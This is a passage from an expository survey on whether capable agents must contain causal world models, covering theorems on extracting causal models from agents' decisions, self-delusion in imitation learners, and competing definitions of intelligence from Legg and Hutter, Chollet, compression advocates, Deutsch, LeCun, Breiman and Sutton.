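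The theorem covers interventions that change a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a fixed value or reversing it. It also covers choosing between such interventions at random. If the agent has zero regret under all of these, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility. If its regret is small, its decisions determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an agent with an approximate causal model can use it to keep its regret low.

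The proof assumes that the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine how good it is, just as a diagnosis doesn't change the disease. It also assumes that no single decision rule is best in every environment, because an agent could follow such a rule and ignore the world. The variables must include every common cause of the others, although the agent need not observe all the variables. Whoever extracts the model has to know what the variables are and what the agent's utility is.

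The theorem also has exceptions of measure zero. For example, a variable may affect how widely the payoff varies but not its average. The best decision never depends on such a variable, so the agent can ignore it.

### A greenhouse with a heater

A small example with invented numbers shows how the proof works. A robot decides each evening whether to cover the plants in a greenhouse. It sees neither the heater nor the frost, but someone tells it about any intervention. Its utilities are:

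| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the plants | 6 | 8 |
| Leave them uncovered | 0 | 10 |

If the probability of frost is p, covering the plants is better on average by 6p − 2(1 − p) = 8p − 2. An experimenter who knew this advantage could work out p, but the experimenter sees only the robot's choice, and so looks for the point at which that choice changes.

Suppose the experimenter wants to know the probability of frost when the heater is off. In that case the robot covers the plants. The experimenter now needs an intervention that makes the other action better, such as preventing frost by some other means, and offers the robot a lottery. With probability q someone turns off the heater, and otherwise someone prevents the frost. The robot knows q but not the outcome. The average advantage of covering is

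q(8p − 2) − 2(1 − q) = 8pq − 2,

so a robot with zero regret starts covering the plants when q reaches 1/(4p). If the experimenter sees the switch at q = 0.357, p must be 0.7.

When the heater is on, the robot leaves the plants uncovered, so the lottery must include an intervention that causes frost. A switch at q = 0.833 implies that the probability of frost is 0.1, so the heater affects frost. If the same method gives a probability of 0.4 when nobody touches the heater, the heater must be on half the time, because the average of 0.7 and 0.1 is 0.4. The robot's choices about covering plants thus reveal the whole causal model. In larger systems, the proof starts from the variables that affect utility directly and works back through their causes.

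Now suppose the robot is allowed a regret of up to 0.2. It can switch anywhere between q = 0.321 and q = 0.393, and the experimenter's estimate of p can fall anywhere between 0.64 and 0.78. If the robot were allowed a regret of 2, it could cover the plants every evening, and the experimenter might learn nothing from its choices. In general, weak causal links disappear from the extracted graph as regret rises, but the method adds no false ones.

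Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 random environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. The method found the correct direction in about 90% of them, compared with 50% for guessing, even when the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in value between the two actions. However, the researchers simulated the agent by calculating the best decision from the true model and adding mistakes, so the test shows that the extraction tolerates errors, but not that trained agents reach this level of competence.

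### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't explain how an agent could acquire its causal knowledge. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that observation alone is almost never enough, so the agent also needs something like a record of interventions or an assumption that mechanisms are independent. A simplicity prior might help, but the proof doesn't use one.

The theorem also does not imply that the agent's own model is short. Suppose ten yes-or-no variables form a chain in which each affects only the next, and the last determines which of two actions is better. Nineteen probabilities describe the chain. An experimenter can leave each variable alone, reverse it, or set it to either value, so there are 4^10 (about a million) combinations of interventions. An agent could store the advantage of one action over the other for every combination and average these numbers when it faces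 a lottery. Its choices would be optimal and indistinguishable from those of an agent that reasons with the 19 probabilities.

A preference for short descriptions would favour the 19 probabilities by a huge margin. A separate argument is that a learner with limited memory and experience would probably need something like them too. *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses that the theorem does not establish whether or how the agent represents the model internally.

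Richens and Everitt hope that people will be able to extract readable causal models from systems that control things nobody understands. The extracted graph is readable in principle because the person extracting it chose the variables. But for an unfamiliar system, finding the right variables may be the hardest part. The method also needs unlimited, exact answers from the agent about interventions that may be impossible to carry out. *Math for AI safety* lists recovering a causal model without such answers as an open problem, and asks whether two models that make the same predictions must have concepts that translate into each other.

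### Goals with many steps

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar theorem for agents that act repeatedly in an unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one and can eventually get from any state to any other. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. A world model here is an approximation of these transition probabilities.

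A goal is a sequence of steps, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*. An agent has a *failure rate* of δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

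√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof uses an agent's bets to estimate probabilities. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3. The goal requires the agent to press the button ten times, and its first action commits it to betting either that the door will open at most k times or that it will open more than k times. The door has a 38% chance of opening at most twice and a 65% chance of opening at most three times. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than k" when k is 2 and switches to "at most k" when k is 3. The method then estimates the probability as (3 − ½)/10, or 0.25. With 100 presses, the agent switches at k = 30, and the estimate is 0.295.

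Each press counts as two steps, so the goal with 100 presses has a depth of 201. At that depth, an agent with a failure rate of 10% could be wrong about the door's probability by at most 0.05. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the limit on the error is 0.003, three times the probability. An agent can therefore be very competent without knowing much about rare events, for which a mechanistic model would often be most useful.

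Richens and colleagues also prove that agents concerned only with the next step need no such model. If button A opens the door more often than button B, an agent that wants the door open immediately should press A, whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. We can tell from its choice which button is better, but we can't narrow down either probability. When the agent bets on a count, it has to compare the probability with a known number. The lottery in the greenhouse also provides a known number, so the 2024 theorem works even for a single decision.

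In an experiment, the researchers generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience in it. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices, using a simpler version of the method. The table shows the average error.

| Maximum setting for goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
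|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked because failures were rare on average. Although the method had no access to the agents' internal models, the experiment provides less evidence about whether competence leads an agent to learn a model, because the researchers had designed these agents to learn one and plan with it.

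*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) offers a better test. Its agent controls a simulated arm called Reacher and has no explicit model, only estimates of the long-term value of each action. The researchers could extract an accurate model from these estimates, although the agent had trained on just four goals. When they varied the network's size, agents that performed better almost always had more accurate models (a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error). This is good evidence that a model can develop without anyone designing it, at least in a simple mechanical system. The method requires access to the agent's value estimates as well as its choices.

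### How competent the agent has to be

The 2025 theorem applies to agents that can pursue any goal up to a certain depth. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) notes that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. The original proof uses only a few of them, but they are strange, because a bet on at most 30 openings in 100 presses is won by any of an astronomical number of sequences. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) also describes this class of goals as unnatural. It instead measures how much information about the environment is contained in the behaviour of agents that maximise a single reward, which may be only part of a full model.

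Cifuentes shows that goals with just two alternative sequences are enough, and extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that knew nothing about the door could choose its bet by tossing a coin and would always have at least half the best possible chance of winning.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the limit on regret for every goal with a limit on average regret, which is closer to how people measure real systems. He also proves that even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities does not generally answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose two buttons each open a door half the time. A hidden coin toss might make both buttons work or both fail, or it might make exactly one of them work. If an agent pressed A and the door stayed shut,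 pressing B would also have failed in the first case but would have opened the door in the second. No goal the agent could pursue depends on which case is true.

The 2025 theorem also guarantees less causal knowledge than the 2024 one. If a state includes altitude and temperature, an agent can plan perfectly using the probabilities of the next state without knowing which variable affects the other. It needs to know this only if someone may intervene on one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

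The result is weaker still when parts of the environment are hidden. Nayebi points out that different hidden dynamics can lead to the same behaviour on every goal of limited depth. A competent agent must still have a memory that distinguishes between histories when the difference affects the outcomes its goals depend on. An agent that only turns the crank of a sealed gearbox doesn't need to know whether there are three gears inside or five. It would need to know if its goals included predicting the wheel's speed after a mechanic replaced the third gear.

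Both original theorems also assume that someone tells the agent its goal or the intervention. Richens and Everitt argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because an agent that copes without the information could ignore it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) examines agents that have to infer their situation from their own history, and so must hold the information about the world in their memory. It credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with extending the 2024 theorem to some sequences of decisions that affect the environment.

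### When a predictor starts to act

An agent that learns only by predicting records may not reach this level of competence. According to *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026), a model of what usually follows an action is not automatically a model of what the action causes. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A predictor trained on records of the expert learns that each box is chosen half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize.

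These predictions are perfect as long as the expert chooses the box. If the predictor instead chooses by imitating the expert, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half. The error arises because it treats its own action as evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. The remedy is to treat the predictor's own actions as interventions, which provide no evidence about their usual causes.

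The error can become worse with experience. In another example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator picks machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is best, relative to any other machine, to a third. But the imitator also treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, which multiplies the odds by six. The odds it gives machine 3 therefore double after a loss. In one run, such an imitator played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds, never tried the best one and won five times. In three runs where the imitator treated its actions as interventions, it came to favour the best machine.

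A preference for short descriptions would not prevent self-delusion, and might encourage it. The rule "the open box contains the prize" takes fewer bits to state than an account in which the prize is hidden and an expert knows where it is, and both fit the records perfectly. They would no longer fit equally well once the records included someone who opened a box without knowing what was inside.

Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the learner acts and the expert then reveals the right action. Recorded demonstrations cannot provide this feedback, because they don't show what would have happened after a different action. More recordings don't help if they all depend on the same hidden knowledge. The problem is small when observations reveal the expert's reasons, as when the predictor can see where the prize is.

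### Learning to experiment from records

Records of an expert's actions can be more useful if the expert knows nothing that the records leave out and has to experiment too. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) generated five-variable systems, each with a different causal graph. An expert first intervened on every variable, then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. A network learned to imitate the expert from records alone. These records showed everything the expert relied on, which avoids the problem of the boxes.

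In the training data, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the tests, D either was the strongest influence on E or lay on the path from that influence to E. The network still discovered the link through its own experiments and achieved close to the best possible result. Its actions matched the expert's better than simple rules such as repeating whichever intervention had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. In another test with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network experimented on exactly those five, even when it had never seen that combination.

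This result is compatible with the limits on learning causes from observation. The network learned passively from data that contained interventions, much as a reader of a scientific paper learns from experiments someone else ran. In training it learned a strategy for finding causal graphs, and it still had to experiment on the test system to find that system's graph. Lampinen and colleagues caution that their systems were small and had no feedback loops, and that active learning is often more effective.

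They also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. In a game about objects that differ in colour, shape and texture, the model had to experiment to find out which feature earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two features. The model could then discover that the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had also selected examples that worked well on the first two features. Language models that now infer the hidden rules of unfamiliar games are much better at experimenting, but their success can't be attributed to passive training alone, because developers also train such models on the results of their own actions.

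Explanations could even determine which rule a network learned when several fitted the training data. In one set of records, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so choosing by any one of the three fitted the data equally well. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose objects by shape, and those whose explanations mentioned texture chose by texture. The people who wrote the explanations therefore supplied the inductive bias that selected the rule.

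## Why mechanisms are treated as central to general intelligence

The theorems about agents show that some kinds of competence require knowledge of how the world works. Whether that competence counts as intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined. Some researchers include the search for mechanisms in their definitions, while others expect mechanisms to follow from good compression. Critics of both groups doubt that anyone can extract mechanisms from data, or that a learner always needs them.

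### Reward in every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew on definitions from psychology and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their mathematical version, an agent takes actions and receives observations and rewards. An environment μ is any computable rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far. The agent's value V(μ) is its expected total reward, which can't exceed 1. Its *universal intelligence* is

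Υ = sum over all environments μ of 2^−K(μ) × V(μ),

where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment. These weights are a universal prior over environments, so the simplest ones count most.

Two of Legg and Hutter's toy environments show how the sum works. In the first, the agent earns 2^−k in cycle k if its last two actions were different. In the second, it stands at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting earns 2^−(k+4) and climbing earns nothing, but after a climb the agent slides down and earns 2^−k in the next cycle. Cycle 1 comes before the agent's first action.

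The table compares an agent that acts at random with a short-sighted agent that knows the rewards and always takes the larger immediate reward. The program lengths are invented.

| | Random agent | Short-sighted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value, alternating actions | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| Value, slide | 0.113 | 0.031 |
| Score in millionths, if the programs take 10 and 12 bits | 150 | 252 |
| Score in millionths, if they take 12 and 10 bits | 140 | 92 |

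The short-sighted agent never climbs, so it does worse on the slide than an agent that sometimes climbs by chance. A difference of two bits determines which of them counts as more intelligent. An agent that adds up the next two rewards before acting earns 0.250 and 0.167, so it beats both with either set of weights.

The agent with the highest possible score is *AIXI*, which Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI extends Solomonoff induction to actions. It starts with the same weights, updates them by Bayes's rule, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Its hypotheses are closer to mechanisms than a pure predictor's, because each specifies how observations respond to actions. AIXI could tell the counting device from the inverting device by forcing an output and observing what followed.

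Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Ockham's razor. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although a more complex polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58. They accept that the simplest hypothesis can be disastrously wrong. In one example, a stranger gives a player $10 each time the player says "yes", but intends to shoot the player for saying it in round 13. Saying "yes" is still the intelligent choice, given what the player knows. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Ockham's razor.

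The measure implies that an intelligent system should do well in most simple environments. The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it plays only chess. Current language models come much closer to doing well in most simple environments, as their near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games show. But people designed those games for other people, so the games are not a sample from the universal prior. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that it is not straightforward to build a practical test from a quantity that a computer can only approach in the limit.

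### A prior that makes AIXI obedient

For Solomonoff induction, the choice of universal computer changes the bound on prediction errors by only a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee. For any computable *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, they construct a computer on which AIXI follows it.

For the policy of doing nothing, Leike and Hutter imagine an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of environments until the agent acts, then gives zero reward forever. They give this environment 100 times the weight of the usual mixture. If AIXI acts, its expected reward is at most 1/101. If it does nothing, its expected reward is the same under both hypotheses, so it stays idle whenever that reward is above 0.01.

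AIXI never corrects the mistake through experience, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions for an idle agent and their relative weights stay at 100 to 1. AIXI could tell them apart with a single intervention, but its prior makes that intervention look too dangerous. A prior of the same kind can keep AIXI on a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin.

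The intelligence measure has the same problem. If the measure and the agent use different computers, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. With a suitable computer, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Researchers can't avoid the weights by looking for an agent that does at least as well as some other agent in every environment and better in at least one, because for each policy, some computable environment rewards it and punishes its rivals. The two-step planner's clear advantage in the toy example therefore can't extend to all environments.

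Leike and Hutter call such computers unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Limiting how many bits one computer needs to simulate another doesn't solve this problem, because someone must still choose which computer to compare against. In the example, the bad computer needs only about seven extra bits to run the ordinary computer's programs. Extra exploration can free an agent from its prior, but it may also lead the agent to try actions it has good reason to think are catastrophic.

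Even with a sensible computer, an agent can score well on the measure without representing any environment or its mechanisms. Leike and Hutter note that an agent could score almost as well as AIXI by storing AIXI's first actions in a long enough table.

### Efficiency in acquiring skills

François Chollet's definition penalises that kind of table. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can buy skill at any single task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, and thinks that the range people can meaningfully measure is the human one. Apart from a weight for its importance, each task contributes

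skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Chollet defines the last three quantities using the shortest program that performs the task well enough. *Priors* are the fraction of this program's information that the system has before training. *Experience* is the sum of the relevant new information that the system receives at each step, divided by the program's total information. *Generalisation difficulty* is the fraction of the program's information still missing from the initial system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training, taken together.

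Suppose two systems reach the same skill, normalised to 1, at a task whose solution takes 1,000 bits. Both start with 200 of these bits, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. The first system learns the task from 300 bits of experience, so it scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1.2. The second needs 800 bits and scores 0.6. If developers had built in the whole solution, the generalisation difficulty and the score would both be zero.

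This definition uses algorithmic information but doesn't treat the shortest program as the best one. Chollet gives the example of two training points on a line, with −0.75 labelled false and 0.15 labelled true. If the next point is −0.1 and its label is true, the very short program "true if x is above 0" fails, while a longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. The example shows that the shortest program for past tasks may discard something that future tasks require. It doesn't show that longer programs generalise better, because the short program would have succeeded if the new point's label had been false.

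Chollet's definition predicts that skill gained from training data should not carry over to new tasks. The first results on ARC-AGI-3 matched this prediction, but GPT-6 Astra later needed fewer moves than the human baseline on nearly every level. That is efficient learning relative to the model's experience within a game. However, training also gave the model a great deal of knowledge about games and programs, which counts as priors, and nobody can calculate how many bits of that knowledge were relevant. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence.

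### Causal stories

People seem to look for mechanisms, which gives psychologists a more direct reason to treat them as central. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, argue that machines should build causal models that support explanation instead of only recognising patterns. They want these models to rest on intuitive theories of physics and psychology, and to consist of parts that a learner can recombine in new situations.

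It is hard to show that people use a causal model when a simple association between features and outcomes would predict just as well. *Constructing causal stories* (Shin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem with three experiments. In the first, 482 people learned which black or white cubes and cylinders switched on a machine. For most participants, only shape or only colour mattered. After 16 trials, the researchers unexpectedly asked which object had just been on the machine. About 45% of people answered correctly, and about 30% chose the other object with the same relevant feature. People who had seen only two trials remembered the object better.

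In the second experiment, 359 people predicted whether a cube sliding down a ramp would cross a finish line. The colours of the cube and the ramp together determined which of four positions the cube reached, but for most participants only one of the colours determined whether it crossed the line. When the researchers asked for the exact position, people often got it wrong but usually chose one on the correct side of the line. Both experiments show that people discard details that don't matter for their goal. Shin and colleagues concede that an association between the relevant colour and the outcome would also explain these errors.

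The third experiment could separate the two accounts. Its 239 participants saw only the cube's starting position and its final position to the right of the ramp. For half of them the ramp sloped down to the right, and for the others it faced the opposite way, so the cube must somehow have gone up it. Both groups learned to predict the outcome equally well. The researchers then turned the ramp round and asked where the cubes would go. The table shows how many people's answers fitted each explanation.

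| Explanation | Trained with the downhill ramp | Trained with the reversed ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes slide downhill | 95 | 7 |
| Something pushes cubes towards the finish line | 6 | 27 |
| The ramp pushes cubes uphill | 0 | 45 |
| None of these | 19 | 40 |

People who had seen the downhill ramp mostly agreed about what would happen when it turned round, while the others disagreed. A causal model with 7 adjustable parameters captured this difference. A feature-based model with 16 did not, because it treats the two groups as mirror images. The models' overall correlations with people's answers were almost the same (0.97 and 0.96), so the evidence for causal stories comes mainly from this difference between the groups.

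People who saw the reversed ramp also faced predictively equivalent models. An agent that pushes and a ramp that pushes predict the same outcomes until someone turns the ramp round, and people with identical evidence chose different explanations. The experiment therefore suggests that people infer mechanisms, but not that they can reliably find the right one. The researchers also supplied the three explanations themselves, and a third of the second group fitted none of them.

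If Lake and colleagues are right, systems that only recognise patterns should fail when the situation changes. The transformer that forecast orbits without finding a force law is evidence for their view. However, the language models that now play unfamiliar games often write causal models as programs, and their developers did not have to build in a separate theory of objects or forces. This supports the claim that causal models are useful, but weakens the case for building them in by hand.

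### Compression as understanding

A system might also acquire causal models simply by learning to compress enough data. Hutter has backed the link between compression and intelligence with a prize for compressing a one-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia below the current record of about 110 megabytes, according to *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. The size of the decompression program counts towards the total, as in a two-part code, so contestants can't hide the text inside it. The contest's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* page describes compression ratios as possible measures of intelligence.

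Compression and prediction are two forms of the same task. *Arithmetic coding* uses a model's predictions to compress a file to a length equal to the model's total log loss on that file, plus at most two bits. Conversely, any compressor defines a predictor that gives more probability to continuations with shorter codes.

Grégoire Delétang and colleagues applied this to large networks in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2024). Chinchilla, trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and speech to 16.4%. The specialised formats PNG and FLAC compressed them to 58.5% and 30.3%, respectively. These figures exclude Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, which take up far more space than the test data. A sender and receiver could avoid transmitting the parameters by training identical networks as the data arrive, but the early data would then take more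 bits to encode because the networks would still predict poorly.

In a 2023 talk, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used compression to explain why learning from unlabelled data helps with other tasks. If two files share structure, an ideal compressor needs fewer bits to compress them together than separately, and the difference is their algorithmic mutual information. A learner that compresses a large collection of text well should therefore already have learned much of the structure that a related task requires.

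The strongest argument that this structure includes mechanisms comes from an example Sutskever gave the same year, of a detective novel whose last page is about to name the culprit. Statistics about common words and names can help a little, but to predict the name with confidence, a reader has to work out who did what and why. Text also contains reports of experiments, repairs and accidents, and a compressor with a wrong causal model needs extra bits to encode any report that contradicts it. With varied enough data, the best compressor should therefore need many correct mechanisms.

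The argument depends on that variety, because records of an undisturbed gearbox take the same number of bits whichever mechanism the compressor's model includes. Even when the mechanism affects the compressed length, the effect may be tiny. The record-setting compressed Wikipedia file contains about 880 million bits, so a causal error that adds 100 bits changes its length by roughly one part in nine million. A slightly better model of punctuation could easily shorten the file by more than 100 bits.

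Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, asks whether the contest's programs learn meaning or only syntax and formatting, and suspects that someone could tune a program very closely to the contest's one-gigabyte text file. The winning program is useful for little besides compressing text, which suggests that compressing the file is not enough for general intelligence. Defenders of compression can reply that one gigabyte is too little data. Language models trained on far more text do have broad abilities, but compressing text is only part of their training.

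*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) tests for compression more directly by asking language models to find formulas or programs that generate sequences. As the sequences became more complex, the models tended to return longer descriptions and eventually the sequence itself. The researchers conclude that further progress requires symbolic methods. They tested older models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models can write working programs for unfamiliar games. This newer success fits their conclusion if writing code counts as a symbolic method, but GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly as well when it only had to describe the rules in words.

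In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes a middle position, in which a system understands a property of its target if it has an internal model that compresses real regularities, predicts reliably and has stable links to what it represents. He thinks neural networks often meet this standard, but with many locally reliable fragments rather than a few general principles. The orbit transformer is a good example.

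### Conjecture and criticism

The physicist David Deutsch, following Karl Popper, argues that learners guess at explanations and then look for errors in them, rather than extracting explanations from data. For Deutsch, a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it explains. A Greek myth attributed winter to a goddess's grief, but her anger would have predicted winter just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace, and it also implies that the southern hemisphere has summer when the northern one has winter.

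Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, builds a research programme on these ideas. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system creates explanatory knowledge, and separates it from competence, the ability to use that knowledge. A system that absorbs physics from textbooks could therefore be very competent without being very intelligent. He also argues that learning from observation alone does not determine the effects of interventions.

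Thomas also regards the choice of a prior or a penalty on description length as itself a conjecture. This is a serious objection to the hope that Ockham's razor will replace guessing, because somebody has to propose the language in which hypotheses are short. It is less of an objection to using MDL to choose between existing conjectures.

His prediction about language models is more doubtful. He argues that a model's architecture, vocabulary and context length fix the set of hypotheses it can represent, and that training only moves it within this set. But a model that can write and run programs can state a vast range of rules. When the symbol in the game LS20 unexpectedly changed colour, an agent added a new kind of device to its program and tested the result, which looks very much like conjecture and criticism. Such agents support Deutsch's account of how to find explanations, but they are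 evidence against the claim that systems trained on data can't find them this way.

### Predicting only what matters

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, agrees that intelligent systems need world models but thinks that many developers require them to predict too much. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes a world model as a causal model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A system can use it to plan by searching for actions that lead to a goal. The state should leave out details that nobody can predict. For example, the ideal gas law relates pressure to volume and temperature without describing individual molecules.

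LeCun's *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) trains one network to summarise each input and another to predict the next summary. If training rewards only easy prediction, the first network can give every input the same summary, which the second can predict perfectly without having learned anything. Training must therefore also reward summaries that retain information about the input.

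People seem to use abstraction in a similar way. Participants in Shin and colleagues' experiments remembered which side of the line a cube reached better than its exact position. Their errors also show the risk of abstraction, which is that a detail irrelevant to one goal may matter for the next. For example, a model that contains only the gas law can't predict what happens when someone opens a hole just large enough for single molecules to pass through.

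LeCun's view implies that predicting every detail exactly should be a poor way to learn about the world. This is plausible for video, where much of the detail is unpredictable. The implication did not hold in ARC-AGI-3's games, where Rodionov's agents did best when their programs had to reproduce every cell on the screen. Those games have no noise, so every wrong cell can reveal a missing rule. LeCun also thinks that a pure language model needs training for every situation it may encounter. Current agents plan well in games they have never played, but many add tools for search and memory, and he no longer counts such systems as pure language models.

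### Accuracy and computation

The statistician Leo Breiman questioned whether a mechanism should be the starting point. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), he criticised colleagues who assumed a simple model of how nature produced their data and then drew conclusions from its parameters. If the model predicts badly, those conclusions describe the model rather than nature. He preferred to treat the mechanism as unknown and look for the algorithm that predicts best.

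Breiman also stressed that many different models can fit almost equally well. With 30 candidate variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a regression, and many of these regressions may have nearly the same error but suggest different causes. He accepted the goal of learning about mechanisms, but thought accurate black boxes would provide more reliable information than simple models that fit badly.

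Research on human choices partly supports him, since Centaur's accurate predictions helped psychologists find and correct a mistake in a readable rule. The orbit experiments are evidence against generalizing from this, because the network with the longer memory forecast better but represented the force less clearly. Accurate predictions are a good way to expose a bad mechanism, but the most accurate model does not necessarily contain the best mechanism. This may not matter to a forecaster who will never intervene.

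Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, has a different objection to built-in mechanisms. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision repeatedly made quick progress by building human knowledge into their systems, but that general methods of search and learning that used more computation later outperformed those systems. He concludes that developers should build in methods for discovering structure rather than the structure people have already discovered.

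Sutton's argument predicts that strengthening general models should help more than adding carefully designed aids. Rodionov's comparisons support this, since changing the model and its reasoning effort improved scores far more than requiring a program did. Smaller experiments in physics provide a counterexample. Researchers recovered the law of gravitation from records of one solar system by using a graph network with two of Newton's laws built in, while a transformer trained on 10 million simulated systems did not learn the law. Sutton could reply that the advantage of built-in laws will disappear with enough computation and more varied data. The experiments were too small to test that, and an astronomer who can observe only one solar system may not be able to wait for more computation and data.
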